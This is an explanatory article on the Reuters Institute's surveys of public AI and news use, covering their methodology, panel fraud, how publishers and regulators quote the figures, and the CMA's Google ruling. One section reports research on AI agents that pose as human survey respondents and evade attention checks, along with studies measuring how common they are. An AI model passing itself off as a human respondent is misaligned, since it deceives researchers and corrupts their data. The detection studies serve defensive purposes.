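# The Reuters Institute's influence on debates about AI and the information ecosystem

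## The institute and what its surveys found about AI

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism is a research centre at the University of Oxford that studies how people get news and how the news business is changing. In recent years it has also run some of the most quoted surveys of how the public uses generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that write text or make images on request). Publishers, regulators and writers on AI risk cite its figures.

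People cite the institute's surveys mostly in arguments about the information ecosystem, meaning the people, organisations and technologies through which a society produces, finds and checks information. Many writers see AI as an epistemic risk to this ecosystem, meaning that it could make people or societies worse at forming true beliefs. The size of that risk depends partly on things surveys can measure, such as how many people get information from AI and whether they believe it. Some of the institute's researchers think the fears about AI misinformation go beyond the evidence, so the institute takes part in this debate as well as supplying figures for it.

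### The institute, its money and its reports

The Reuters Institute dates from 2006, according to rcmediafreedom.eu's *Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism*. It is part of Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, not the Reuters news agency. Its core funding comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable foundation of the company that owns Reuters.

In the list of funders that the Reuters Institute (2025) published in November 2025, the only name in the top band, over £1 million, is the Google News Initiative, Google's programme of support for journalism. The Thomson Reuters Foundation is in the £200,000 to £500,000 band, as is YouTube, which Google owns. Google has an interest in the survey results because the surveys ask people about its products, including its Gemini chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. That is a reason to look at the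 questions carefully, though it is not evidence that the results are wrong.

Most of the institute's AI research comes from its AI and the Future of News project. Fletcher, who leads the project's research, describes it in *AI and the Future of News* as work on how news organisations use AI and what the public thinks about AI and news. The project also does its own reporting and brings Oxford computer scientists into the discussion. Reuters gave the project seed funding.

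Three of the institute's regular surveys are relevant here. The Digital News Report, published every June, is its oldest survey of the public. The 2026 edition drew on almost 100,000 interviews with online news consumers in 48 markets, according to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). The Generative AI and News Report is newer and much narrower. It covered Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US in 2024 and 2025, and the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), by Felix Simon, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Richard Fletcher, added Australia, Finland and Norway. Journalism, Media and Technology Trends and Predictions is a yearly report based on a survey of senior editors, executives and digital leaders in more than 50 countries, according to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (2026). Its figures therefore show what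 people in the industry expect, not what the public does.

The polling company YouGov runs both public surveys using an opt-in online panel, a pool of people who have volunteered to answer web surveys, usually for small rewards. According to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), YouGov recruits about 2,000 people per country for the AI survey, filling quotas for age, gender, region and political leaning, and then weights the answers to match census or similar data. The institute writes the questions and interprets the answers. Because this is a non-probability sample, each person's chance of selection is unknown and a conventional margin of error can't be computed. As a rule of thumb, the researchers instead ignore differences of two percentage points or less. The panel also misses people who are offline, and the answers record what people say they do, not behavior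 measured by a log or meter.

### How many people use AI, and what for

The institute has now asked some of the AI survey's questions three times. The table gives average percentages across the six original countries, based on all respondents, not just AI users.

| Used generative AI in the last week | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any purpose | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| To get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
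| To get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

The 38% very probably covers only the six countries, though accounts differ. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which an AI system drafted and Abu-Fadel edited, attributes it to all nine. That article draws on *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) by Simon, one of the report's own authors, who ties the 51% and the 9% to the six countries but gives the 38% only as a figure "across countries". However, he sets it beside the 24% and the 11%, which can only come from the six, and the three figures form a proper trend only if the 38% does too. An unofficial summary, fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), also says the researchers restricted all trend analysis to the countries present in every wave, but its citation misdates the report to 2012, so it is weak evidence on its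 own.

In 2025 the Reuters Institute compared the jump in weekly use of generative AI from 18% to 34% with the growth of the early internet, which took about three years to rise by a similar amount in the same countries. Nielsen, in *Politicians are increasingly intense use of genAI*, a page of posts on his own site, writes that generative AI reached half the population in less than four years, which he judges faster than smartphones and about as fast as social media, at least in the American data. YouGov did the 2025 fieldwork in June and July and the 2026 fieldwork, according to fg-zettelkasten, between mid-August and late September, so the latest increase covers closer to fourteen months than a year. Growth also came at different times in different countries. Weekly use in the US rose only from 31% to 36% between 2024 and 2025, when it roughly doubled in most of the other countries, and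 then reached 49% in 2026.

In 2025, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used a generative AI system in the previous week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. The Reuters Institute found that ChatGPT accounted for most of this difference. The age gap was minimal for Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, which are built into products people already have.

Getting information overtook making text, images and other media as the main use of AI in 2025. Much of this resembles what people do with a search engine. Simon reports that in 2026, 24% had used AI in the past week to research a topic, 20% to ask for advice, and 18% to answer a factual question, up from 6% in 2024. Fewer than one in five weekly users of AI got news from it. But someone who asks a chatbot what a new tariff will do to prices might well tick "researching a topic" and not "news", so the 9% who reported getting news from AI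 could understate how often people encounter current affairs this way.

The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report tracks AI use for news separately, and its figures are not directly comparable with those from the AI survey. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of that report, found that weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. The report asks about standalone chatbots as one of many ways to get news and averages the results across dozens of markets, while the AI survey covers six. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe, which the AI survey mostly leaves out. Combining the 7% from one survey with the 9% from the other would show a trend that neither found.

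Only 1% of respondents in the Digital News Report called AI their main source of news. Use is heaviest among people who already follow the news closely: 18% of the most intensive news consumers get some of their news from chatbots, against 7% of those who look at news once a day. So for now chatbots mostly supplement other news sources and seldom replace them. This fits how people use them: across the 45 markets where YouGov asked, 42% of users had asked a follow-up question about a story, 35% had asked for the latest news and 33% had asked the chatbot to judge how reliable a news source was. The last use is striking because people are relying on a technology that many worry about to help check information.

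### AI met on purpose and by accident

Simon argues that deliberate use of AI systems, the subject so far, is only half of the change. In his account, AI has become an information intermediary, a service that stands between people and original sources and shapes what reaches them, as search engines and social networks already do. People may use it deliberately, by typing a question into ChatGPT, or encounter it incidentally, inside a service they were using for something else.

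The most common form of incidental exposure to AI is the AI search answer, a machine-written summary shown with search results, such as Google's AI Overviews. In the 2026 survey, 57% of respondents said they had seen or engaged with one in the past week. That is more than the 51% who had used a standalone system, and it includes people who have never chosen to use AI. News organisations also expose people to AI. 24% of respondents had seen a label saying that content was made with AI, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of a news story.

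Incidental exposure to AI depends on which features companies have launched. In 2025, an average of 54% of respondents across six countries reported seeing AI search answers, ranging from 70% in Argentina to 29% in France, where Google had not yet launched its AI Overviews. The average has therefore barely changed since, while deliberate use of AI has risen sharply. Survey responses about incidental exposure are also the most vulnerable to faulty memory, because people have to notice that a summary was generated by AI and then remember seeing it.

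People who truthfully say they never use AI for news may still read an AI-generated paragraph about an election at the top of a search page, so the small figures for news use may not capture everyone who reads AI-written text about the news. The Reuters Institute notes that Google withholds AI Overviews from some searches about breaking news but shows them for more contextual questions about the same events.

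Deliberate use of AI also seems to be reducing use of older sources. People who use AI for information told the researchers that they now use both news and search engines less, with a larger reported drop for search. This worries publishers because search engines send them referral traffic (visits that reach a site from another service), and an AI answer may leave people with no reason to click through to the original source. Self-reports are a weak guide to how often people actually follow the links. AI agents, which carry out tasks for the user, were still marginal in these surveys. In the 2026 wave, 67% had not used one in the past week and only 14% had used one for a real task.

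### Who trusts the answers

The institute's trust figures range from 17% to 76%, and people quote both the lowest and the highest. Nearly all of the difference comes from which respondents each percentage is based on and what they were asked.

The low figures come from the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report chapter. In 2026, 20% of the public said they trusted news from AI chatbots, while 37% said they trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. If *u* is the users' share of the sample, then 0.44*u* + 0.17(1 − *u*) = 0.20, which gives *u* ≈ 0.11. Rounding could shift this by a few points, but it is close to the 10% who use chatbots for news and far below the third or half who use AI for any purpose in the other survey. So the "users" are almost certainly people who get news from chatbots, and the "non-users" include many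 people who regularly use ChatGPT for other things.

The high figures come from the autumn 2026 survey. Simon reports that 75% of people who had asked an AI system factual questions trusted its output, as did 76% of those who had asked for advice and 72% of those who had got news from one. Since about 9% of respondents use AI for news, the 72% amounts to six or seven in every hundred respondents.

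The figures for what sounds like the same group still differ, at 44% and 72%. The surveys covered different countries, but the more likely explanation is that they asked different questions. One asked whether people trust news from chatbots in general, and the other asked whether they trust the answers they got themselves. People often rate their own experience of something above the thing as a whole.

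Neither number shows whether use creates trust or trust leads to use. People who distrust chatbots have little reason to get news from them, so the users are a self-selected group. The numbers also don't show whether the answers deserve trust. The researchers tested respondents' AI literacy with true-or-false items, which gives some indication of how informed their trust is. According to fg-zettelkasten, people who scored higher were slightly less likely to use or trust AI, once the analysis allowed for how many AI systems they had heard of. Knowing about the technology's limitations explained most of the effect.

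Trust is also a poor explanation of why people use AI. Asked for their reasons, 64% of respondents chose faster or easier answers and 56% chose being able to interact in ordinary language. Only 21% said that AI gave them more reliable information than other sources. Simon calls faster or easier answers the main reason for use, but respondents must have been able to choose several reasons, since the percentages add up to well over 100. He concludes that people use AI to reduce friction.

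The Digital News Report evidence points slightly the other way. Markets with more trust in chatbots also have more people using them for news, and this link is considerably stronger than it is for social media. Both findings could be true, since people may need a minimum of trust before they ask a chatbot about the news, then keep using it because it is quick. The convenience finding is more worrying for epistemic risk, because people who choose a source for its speed may not leave it if it becomes less accurate.

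### The comfort gap

Since 2024, the Reuters Institute has asked people how comfortable they would be with news made in different ways, and comfort falls as AI does more of the work. In 2025, 62% were comfortable with news made entirely by humans, 43% with news led by a human with some help from AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI with human oversight, and 12% with news made entirely by AI. The institute calls the difference in comfort between human-made and AI-made news the comfort gap. The gap between entirely human-made and entirely AI-made news was 50 percentage points, and a gap appeared in every country and demographic group.

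People's comfort with AI in news depends as much on what it does as on how much of it is used. In the same survey, 55% were comfortable with AI correcting spelling and grammar and 53% with translation, but only 26% were comfortable with a realistic AI image where no photograph existed, and 19% with an artificial presenter or author. People seem to mind AI least where they would never see it. Only 33% thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it.

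These attitudes have hardly changed while use has nearly tripled. In 2026, comfort with entirely AI-made news was again 12%, and with human oversight it was 19%. Abu-Fadel describes the 19% as a rise over full automation, but under the institute's two-point rule it is no change from the year before. Nielsen calls public attitudes to AI in news "relatively settled". Comfort with human-made news, however, rose from 58% in 2024 to 62% in 2025 and, according to fg-zettelkasten, to 67% in 2026. If the 2026 figure is right, the gap between human-made and entirely AI-made news has widened to 55 points, all because comfort with human-made news has risen. Part of the latest increase may reflect the addition of three countries to the survey.

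Familiarity has not narrowed the gap so far. People do not seem to object to AI as such. Nielsen reports that more people expect good than harm for society from the use of AI in science and health care, and even from its use by AI companies, but pessimists outnumber optimists about its use by news media. Politicians and political parties do worst, with pessimists ahead by 25 points.

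## How far the survey figures can be trusted

The institute's figures on how the public uses AI are based on YouGov's opt-in panels, whose members are not representative of a country's population.

### From a panel to a percentage

YouGov uses quotas and weighting to make a sample from such a panel resemble the population. The quotas are targets for how many people to interview from each group, such as women, over-55s or residents of a particular region. YouGov then weights the answers to correct any remaining imbalance. If people under 25 make up 10% of a country's adults but only 8% of the sample, each of their answers counts as 1.25 answers.

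The corrections only work for the characteristics YouGov includes, and in the 2025 AI survey those did not include education. The Reuters Institute acknowledges that people who join online panels tend to be well educated and socially and politically active. People with degrees were also more likely to get news from AI in the 2025 survey, so its figures for AI use are probably somewhat too high. The Digital News Report is better protected against this because, according to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology*, YouGov set education quotas in 2026 everywhere except Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Peru and Thailand.

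Leaving out people who are offline also raises the figures, since they can't use chatbots. This hardly matters in northern and western Europe, where over 95% of people are typically online, but only 70% of people are online in India and 78% in South Africa. The samples from India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa represent younger English-speakers rather than the whole population, and in Kenya and Nigeria YouGov interviewed nobody over 50. A chart in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* shows comparatively high use of chatbots for news, and trust in that news, in the same four countries. This is likely due in part to who was sampled.

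A random sample would come with a margin of error, which measures how far a result could be off through the luck of the draw. At the usual 95% confidence level the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people in the sample. For a share of 50% and a sample of 2,000, the usual number per country, this gives 2.2 percentage points. The formula assumes that chance decided who took part. In an opt-in panel people decided for themselves, so the calculation has no basis.

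The institute ignores differences of two points or less. This rule is a little lenient for comparing a single country's results between two years, because both samples have sampling error. For two random samples of 2,000, the margin of error on the difference would be 3.1 points for figures near 50%, compared with 2.2 points for one sample alone. The rule is strict for the six-country averages, which rest on about 12,000 interviews a year, because the same calculation gives a margin of 1.3 points.

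Chance is a smaller problem than a panel that attracts an unrepresentative mix of people. More interviews reduce the effect of chance but don't correct the mix, so the Digital News Report's almost 100,000 interviews could produce a very precise estimate that is still wrong.

Even a representative sample can produce inaccurate results. The institute warns that respondents forget things, give answers that make them look good, and may not understand terms such as "generative AI" as experts do. It's hard to know whether this makes the figures for AI use too high or too low, because some people use AI without realising it, while others may call any clever software AI. The way a questionnaire presents its options can also affect the answers. In 2026 the institute discovered a problem with how respondents had been shown the names of social networks, and YouGov had to ask those questions again in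 every market.

### Careless and fraudulent answers

People who take surveys for rewards have a reason to finish quickly, whether or not their answers are true. The Pew Research Center calls those who rush through without regard for the truth "bogus respondents". In an early study of online political polls, Pew found that 4% to 7% of opt-in respondents gave untruthful or illogical answers about themselves, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*.

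False answers aren't spread evenly across a sample. Pew Research Center (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among adults under 30, 12% said they did, though the true share rounds to zero. Among respondents who identified as Hispanic, 24% said they did, compared with 2% of everyone else. Pew suspects that some respondents claim to be young or Hispanic to avoid being screened out and losing the reward.

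Pew then checked a widely reported opt-in poll from December 2023, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. It asked the same question, in the same words, of 5,140 adults from a panel it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Only 3% of those under 30 agreed. The opt-in poll also found that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion, compared with 23% in Pew's survey.

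Sides (2024) points out in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* that YouGov ran the opt-in poll for The Economist. Sides, who uses YouGov's data in academic work, still thinks YouGov is one of the better pollsters of its kind, and notes that opt-in polls were more accurate than random-sample polls in the 2020 US presidential election. Sides advises caution about results that depend on a small group, such as young people, answering truthfully about a controversial subject.

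Few people use AI for news, and use is highest among the young, the age group in which Pew found the largest errors. In the 2025 AI survey, 8% of people aged 18 to 24 said they had got news from AI in the past week, against 5% of those aged 55 and over. A few careless respondents claiming to be young could produce that three-point gap on their own, but not the 39-point gap between the same age groups in weekly use of AI for any purpose.

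Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of respondents answer carelessly and half of them tick "yes" to any question. The reported share is then 96% of the true share plus two points. A true 3% appears as about 4.9%, and a true 6% as about 7.8%. Use has doubled, but the survey shows it rising by only about 60%. The increase in percentage points hardly changes, at 2.9 instead of 3. Larger shares are also barely affected, with a true 34% appearing as 34.6%. Claims that use of AI for news has doubled or tripled are therefore less reliable than the reported rise in percentage points.

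Comparing surveys over time only works if the proportion of careless respondents stays the same. YouGov has had to withdraw one result for which that proportion probably changed. In April 2025 the Bible Society, a British Christian charity, published *The Quiet Revival*, based on YouGov's polling. It reported that 12% of people in England and Wales went to church at least monthly in 2024, up from 8% in 2018, with a particular rise among the young. The British Social Attitudes survey, which picks people at random from a list of addresses, found a decline. According to NatCen's *No revival in sight* (2026), the share of adults attending a Christian service every week fell from 8% to 5% over the same years, and from 5% to 3% among people under 35.

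YouGov later re-analysed its data and found fraudulent respondents in some of the groups the survey had emphasised, enough to make "a few points difference to the key result". It accepted full responsibility and said its staff had not properly applied some anti-fraud measures in 2024. The Bible Society had repeatedly asked about the method and received assurances, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*.

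YouGov argues that this survey was unusually exposed to fraud because it used combined quotas for age and ethnicity, and fraudsters pose as people from hard-to-reach groups in the hope of getting more surveys and rewards. It says it has since strengthened its checks and that under 1% of its UK panellists now fail them. That is reassuring for the UK, but the institute's surveys cover dozens of other countries. YouGov also says it doesn't rely on other companies' panels, but the institute's description of its method refers to "panel partners", which suggests that other companies supply some of the respondents.

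This does not show that the institute's own data had the same fault. But YouGov said the fraud rate was higher than usual for its polls at the time, which implies that other polls had some fraud too, and the first AI survey also dates from 2024. If YouGov has since removed many of the false respondents, the 2024 figures contain more false answers than the 2026 ones, and AI use may have grown more than the surveys reported.

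Even if false respondents inflated the figures for AI use, they couldn't explain the main trend. For weekly AI use to appear to rise from 18% to 51% with no real change, about 40% of the 2026 sample would have to be false respondents who all ticked "yes". The rise in AI use for news, from 3% to 9%, is much easier to distort. Fraudulent answers from a few percent of the sample, the level YouGov admitted in the church survey, would account for a large part of it.

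### Answers written by AI

Since 2025, survey researchers have also worried that some respondents may be AI systems. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that could complete online surveys while posing as a consistent person. It passed nearly all the standard attention checks, according to the abstract reproduced in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). His study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), won one of the journal's prizes. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports his conclusion that researchers can no longer trust that survey answers come from real people.

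Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey once someone gives it the link. To do damage in a managed panel, it would also have to build a believable account history and avoid checks that look for suspicious patterns across many surveys. They add that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can test the main claims. PNAS rejected their letter. One of the group works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another has advised it.

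Prolific also paid for a study of how common such answers are. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers found that under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably didn't write, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, looked suspicious. Westwood replied that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detection tool.

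The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave their detection tests to 211 people in person to see how often humans fail them, and 2.4% failed. They then ran the same survey on seven online platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each. The failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted in text, so these rates don't show the exact share of AI agents.

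YouGov was not among the seven, so its rate remains unknown. The wide range shows that a panel's quality depends heavily on who runs it. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on the study, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) judge that reputable platforms can still keep their data fairly clean, but they worry that this depends on cost. Zhang and colleagues' tests never caught one agent, but it cost about six times what a participant earned, and AI is getting cheaper. Stricter identity checks would help, but they would also deter people who have reason to avoid being on a register, making samples less representative.

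People who let an AI agent fill in questionnaires are AI users, and probably enthusiastic ones. Zhang and colleagues found that respondents who failed their tests rated using AI to answer surveys as much more ethical than other respondents did. If such people are more common in panels than in the population, the institute's figures for AI use and approval would be too high. The 2026 figure of 14% for people who said they had used an AI agent for a real task seems especially vulnerable to this bias.

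The most direct way to settle doubts about the survey figures would be to ask a random sample the institute's questions, as Pew did with a question about the Holocaust.

### What people say and what they click

Researchers can compare the answers to some questions with records of behavior. In the 2025 AI survey, 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links in them, 37% said sometimes and 28% said rarely or never.

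Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits, according to Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary.

The 33% and the 1% don't directly contradict each other, because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of visits. If one person makes 50 visits and never clicks, and another makes two and clicks both times, half of the people always click, but only 4% of the visits end in a click.

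Still, this can't explain the whole difference. If "often" means at least one visit in five, and only 1% of all visits include a click, then the people who click often could account for no more than 5% of visits. It is hard to believe that a third of users make so few of the visits.

Some respondents probably exaggerate, and others may also have been thinking of the ordinary results below the summary. If clicks on those results count, people clicked something in up to 9% of visits, and the frequent clickers could account for as much as 45% of searches, which is quite plausible. The data also differ in date and place, since the institute's figures average six countries and Pew's cover only Americans. But the browsing records deserve much more weight as a measure of how often people follow the links in AI search answers.

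According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Google disputes Pew's results, saying the study used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", meaning that the searches were not typical. Pew's data also describe only what people did when a summary appeared, and can't show how much of the drop from 15% to 8% the summary caused. Google doesn't show summaries at random, and some of the searches that bring one up may be simple questions that would have led to few clicks anyway.

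Self-reports are more reliable on whether people see AI search answers at all. In the 2025 survey, 61% of Americans said they had seen one in the past week. In Pew's records, 58% had made at least one Google search that produced a summary during the month. The survey figure may be a little high, since it covers a week rather than a month, but Pew's records cover only Google, and only browsing that people agreed to share. The two figures are surprisingly close, given how easily people could miss or forget these summaries.

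### How a 4% figure changed its meaning

Journalists often misreport what a percentage is a share of. Fortune (2025) reported Pew's 8% of visits as 8% of users, and a headline in The Decoder changed the 1% of visits to "only 1 percent of users". Someone who makes 100 searches and follows one link has clicked in 1% of visits, but still counts as a user who clicks. The share of users who click at least occasionally is therefore probably much higher than either number.

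The 4% click-through figure for AI chatbots in the 2026 Digital News Report may be the Reuters Institute's most misleading figure when quoted alone. Across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original news sources, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. All three are shares of everyone surveyed, including people who never use these services for news. The institute chose this base because the services have audiences of very different sizes. This base suits a publisher who wants to know where regular readers might come from, but it doesn't show how a typical chatbot user behaves.

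Only 9% of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news. Dividing 4% by 9% gives 44%, so nearly half of the people who get news from chatbots say they regularly click through. Both numbers are rounded, so the share could be anywhere from 3.5/9.5 to 4.5/8.5, or about 37% to 53%.

The Decoder's summary of the report put the 4% in the same sentence as the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news. A reader of that sentence would naturally conclude that 4% of chatbot users check the sources, which is about a tenth of the share who say they do. That share is also 44%, but only the trust figure appears in the report. The article gives the correct base for the 4% further down, but under a heading that says almost nobody clicks through, and it goes on to argue that people could verify AI answers and don't.

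The 4% figure doesn't support that conclusion, because most of the people counted as not clicking never use a chatbot for news. The conclusion may still be right, since the 44% figure is self-reported and the comparison with Pew's records suggests that people overstate how often they follow links.

Comparisons between countries need the same care. In the UK, 1% of all respondents regularly clicked through from chatbots, compared with 3% in Spain, 4% in Argentina and 8% in South Korea. The gap between the UK and Spain is within the institute's two-point rule, and the larger gaps partly reflect differences in how many people use chatbots for news.

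The institute also asked people why they click through, but only those who do could answer, so the base is even smaller. Among chatbot users, 51% said they wanted more detail, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Chatbot users were more likely than the others to want to verify the news (44%) or check its source (43%), which suggests that some of them treat a chatbot's answer as something to check. In a single country, though, 9% of 2,000 respondents is only 180 people, and fewer still click through, so these motives are much safer to quote as an average across all 27 markets than for any one of them.

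## How publishers and regulators use the figures on AI search

Publishers earn money from visits through advertising and subscriptions, so the number of readers who follow links from Google matters a great deal to them. The institute's *Journalism, Media and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026* includes a forecast that traffic from search engines will fall by 43%, and a measured fall of a third in traffic from Google search.

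### A forecast and a measurement

The forecast comes from a survey of 280 media leaders in 51 countries, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The leaders expected search referrals to fall by 43% within three years, and about a fifth expected to lose more than 75%. Press Gazette counts 64 editors-in-chief and 64 chief executives in the group. The institute selects respondents for their senior jobs rather than at random from the world's publishers.

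The 43% figure is therefore a summary of opinions, and it gives the editor of a small site the same weight as the head of a national newspaper. If it is a simple mean, the most pessimistic fifth of respondents, who expected to lose at least 75%, account for at least 15 of the 43 percentage points, and the rest expected to lose at most 35% on average. *Trends and Predictions 2025*, by Newman and Cherubini, had already found that up to 74% of 326 news leaders were worried about losing search traffic to AI answers.

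Chartbeat, a company whose software counts visits to publishers' websites, measured the fall in traffic. Across more than 2,500 news sites, traffic from Google search fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025. Traffic from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, fell by 21%. These counts are far better evidence of what has already happened than a survey, though they cover only sites in Chartbeat's data.

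The figure is weaker evidence of why traffic fell. Press Gazette notes that publishers of weather, TV guides and horoscopes were more likely to have lost traffic, which the institute's report connects to Google's AI summaries. That makes sense, since people can get all they want to know about tomorrow's weather from a summary. But traffic from Discover, which people see without searching, fell too. The US presidential election in November 2024 also probably raised the starting figure for American news sites.

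PPC Land combined the 33% and 43% figures, writing that publishers expected "an additional 43% decline". There is no sound basis for combining them, because the 33% describes Chartbeat's sites and the 43% is what a different set of people expect for their own companies. Some of those companies may have lost much less than a third of their traffic, and others more. A reader of PPC Land's sentence would naturally multiply the figures and wrongly conclude that publishers expected to keep about 38% of their original traffic (0.67 × 0.57).

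PPC Land also took the survey as confirmation that the decline shows no sign of reversing, but the survey measured expectations, which can't confirm a trend. The expected loss of 43% over three years is about 17% a year, roughly half the pace that Chartbeat measured. Three more years at Chartbeat's pace would remove 70% of search traffic. If the leaders' own sites had fared like those Chartbeat tracked, most leaders expected the decline to slow, and only the most pessimistic fifth expected it to continue at that pace or get worse.

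The same article shortened "search traffic" to "traffic", which makes the forecast sound much worse. The *Consultation* (2026) by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), uses data the CMA requested from 13 news publishers. Google search supplied about 28% of their traffic and Discover another 9%. A publisher with that mix would lose 12% of all visits if its search visits fell by 43%. The press regulator Impress and four publishers' associations report in their *Response to the Competition and Market Authority's (CMA) Consultation* that some members depend on search for up to 90% of their traffic. At 90%, the same fall in search visits would reduce all visits by 39%.

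PPC Land also misread another set of data, in which web search fell from 51% to 27% of referrals in about two years. It reported that publishers had lost half their Google search traffic, but search's share of referrals can halve without any loss of search traffic. If a site's search visits stay at 51 while its total referrals grow from 100 to 189, search's share also drops from 51% to 27%.

### How campaigners and journalists quote the figures

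The 43% figure reached the CMA without its original source. The Public Interest News Foundation's *Google's general search services* (2026), a charity's submission to the regulator, credits the finding to the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank. The submission doesn't mention the Reuters Institute, although the number and the three-year period are those of its forecast. It is more careful than much of the coverage in making clear that publishers were predicting the fall. But an official who read it would not learn that the publishers were 280 people in 51 countries, and might reasonably assume that IPPR had surveyed British ones.

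In *Artificial intelligence*, an article for the International Bar Association, Cousins (2026) names the institute and correctly reports its survey finding that around a fifth of media leaders expect to lose more than 75% of their search traffic, but says the loss is "due to AI on search engines". The institute didn't ask about the cause. Most of the leaders probably did have AI in mind, but they could also have been thinking of changes to Google's rankings or of younger readers moving to video. The finding also appears in the paragraph after the CMA's decision on Google, so readers could easily assume that the regulator relied on it.

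IPPR's *AI's got news for you* (Powell and Jung, 2026) gives 24% as the share of people who use AI to seek information every week. This is very probably the six-country average from the institute's 2025 AI survey, which was also 24%. If so, "people" means online adults in countries as different as Argentina and Japan, which is a loose fit for a report about British policy. The figure also dated quickly, since the average had reached 38% by the autumn.

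IPPR's proposals don't depend on the exact share, however. It uses the 24% figure to show that the subject deserves attention, and 20% or 38% would have shown that too. According to Digital Watch's *AI news needs 'nutrition labels', UK think tank says*, IPPR wants standard labels showing which sources an AI answer draws on, and a licensing system through which publishers could negotiate payment. IPPR also found that some AI platforms rely heavily on outlets they have licensing agreements with.

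Other publishers argued mainly from different evidence. Impress and its partners told the CMA that some members had lost 30% to 40% of their traffic overnight after Google changed its algorithms, and cited the CMA's own estimate that Google supplies 37% of referrals. *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google's general search services*, by DMG Media, the owner of the Daily Mail, focuses on how Google gathers and uses articles. DMG Media wanted Google to run separate crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) for search and for AI, so that publishers could block one and not the other.

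The UK Parliament has also drawn on the institute's people for arguments. In *The future of news*, a House of Lords committee considers whether AI will make good journalism more valuable. It quotes Nielsen's warning that some publishers may end up using AI to more efficiently produce work that "audiences and advertisers increasingly do not value". The committee concludes that generic content will probably become less useful to both AI companies and discerning readers. Nielsen's remark supports that conclusion as expert opinion, without an accompanying survey result.

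### What the CMA relied on

The CMA's action against Google is a good test of whether the institute's figures are also used as proof. In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal label for a company with substantial and entrenched market power. This status lets the CMA impose proportionate rules on the company. The CMA proposed a rule on publishers' content in January 2026 and imposed it on 3 June.

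The CMA's case starts from the view that publishers have no real choice about appearing in Google's AI Overviews. They can keep an article out with a setting called "nosnippet", but this also removes the descriptive text under their link in the ordinary results. Google's own research, published in a 2019 blog post calling for changes to the EU's copyright directive, found that showing less detail about publishers' pages cut their traffic by 45%. The CMA now uses this finding against Google, arguing that a publisher that wants to avoid the AI summary has to accept a large loss of ordinary search visits.

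The CMA then had to show that the summaries matter, so it used a randomised controlled trial that Google had run internally. The trial compared what happened when Google showed an AI Overview with what happened when it didn't, in searches that would normally produce one. Because chance decided who saw the summary, the two groups should have been alike in every other way, and any difference in clicks should come from the summary. Neither Chartbeat's totals nor Pew's browsing records can isolate the effect this way. The CMA reports that clicks to publishers' sites fell when the summary appeared, but it has redacted the percentage.

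That redaction helps explain why people keep quoting the institute. The best measurement of how AI Overviews affect publishers is secret, so anyone who needs a number for an article or a submission has to use a public one.

The CMA doesn't cite the institute in its opening account of the problem or in paragraphs 5.27 to 5.48, where it sets out the benefits it expects and where a forecast of falling traffic would fit most naturally. One footnote in those paragraphs cites the Reuters news agency on Google's deal with Reddit. Another cites a study by Sacha Altay and two colleagues, which found that following news on social media improves people's knowledge. Altay has written with Simon about misinformation, but the study isn't about AI and isn't one of the institute's surveys.

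The CMA could do without the forecast because its calculation of benefits assumes only a small effect. It estimates the digital revenue of UK web publishers at between £3.5 billion and £9 billion a year, and assumes that the rule protects 0.2% of it. After discounting, that is worth £6 million to £17 million a year. The CMA applies the same 0.2% to the value people get from reading the web, which adds £26 million to £94 million. The total is £32 million to £111 million, compared with costs to Google of up to £40 million.

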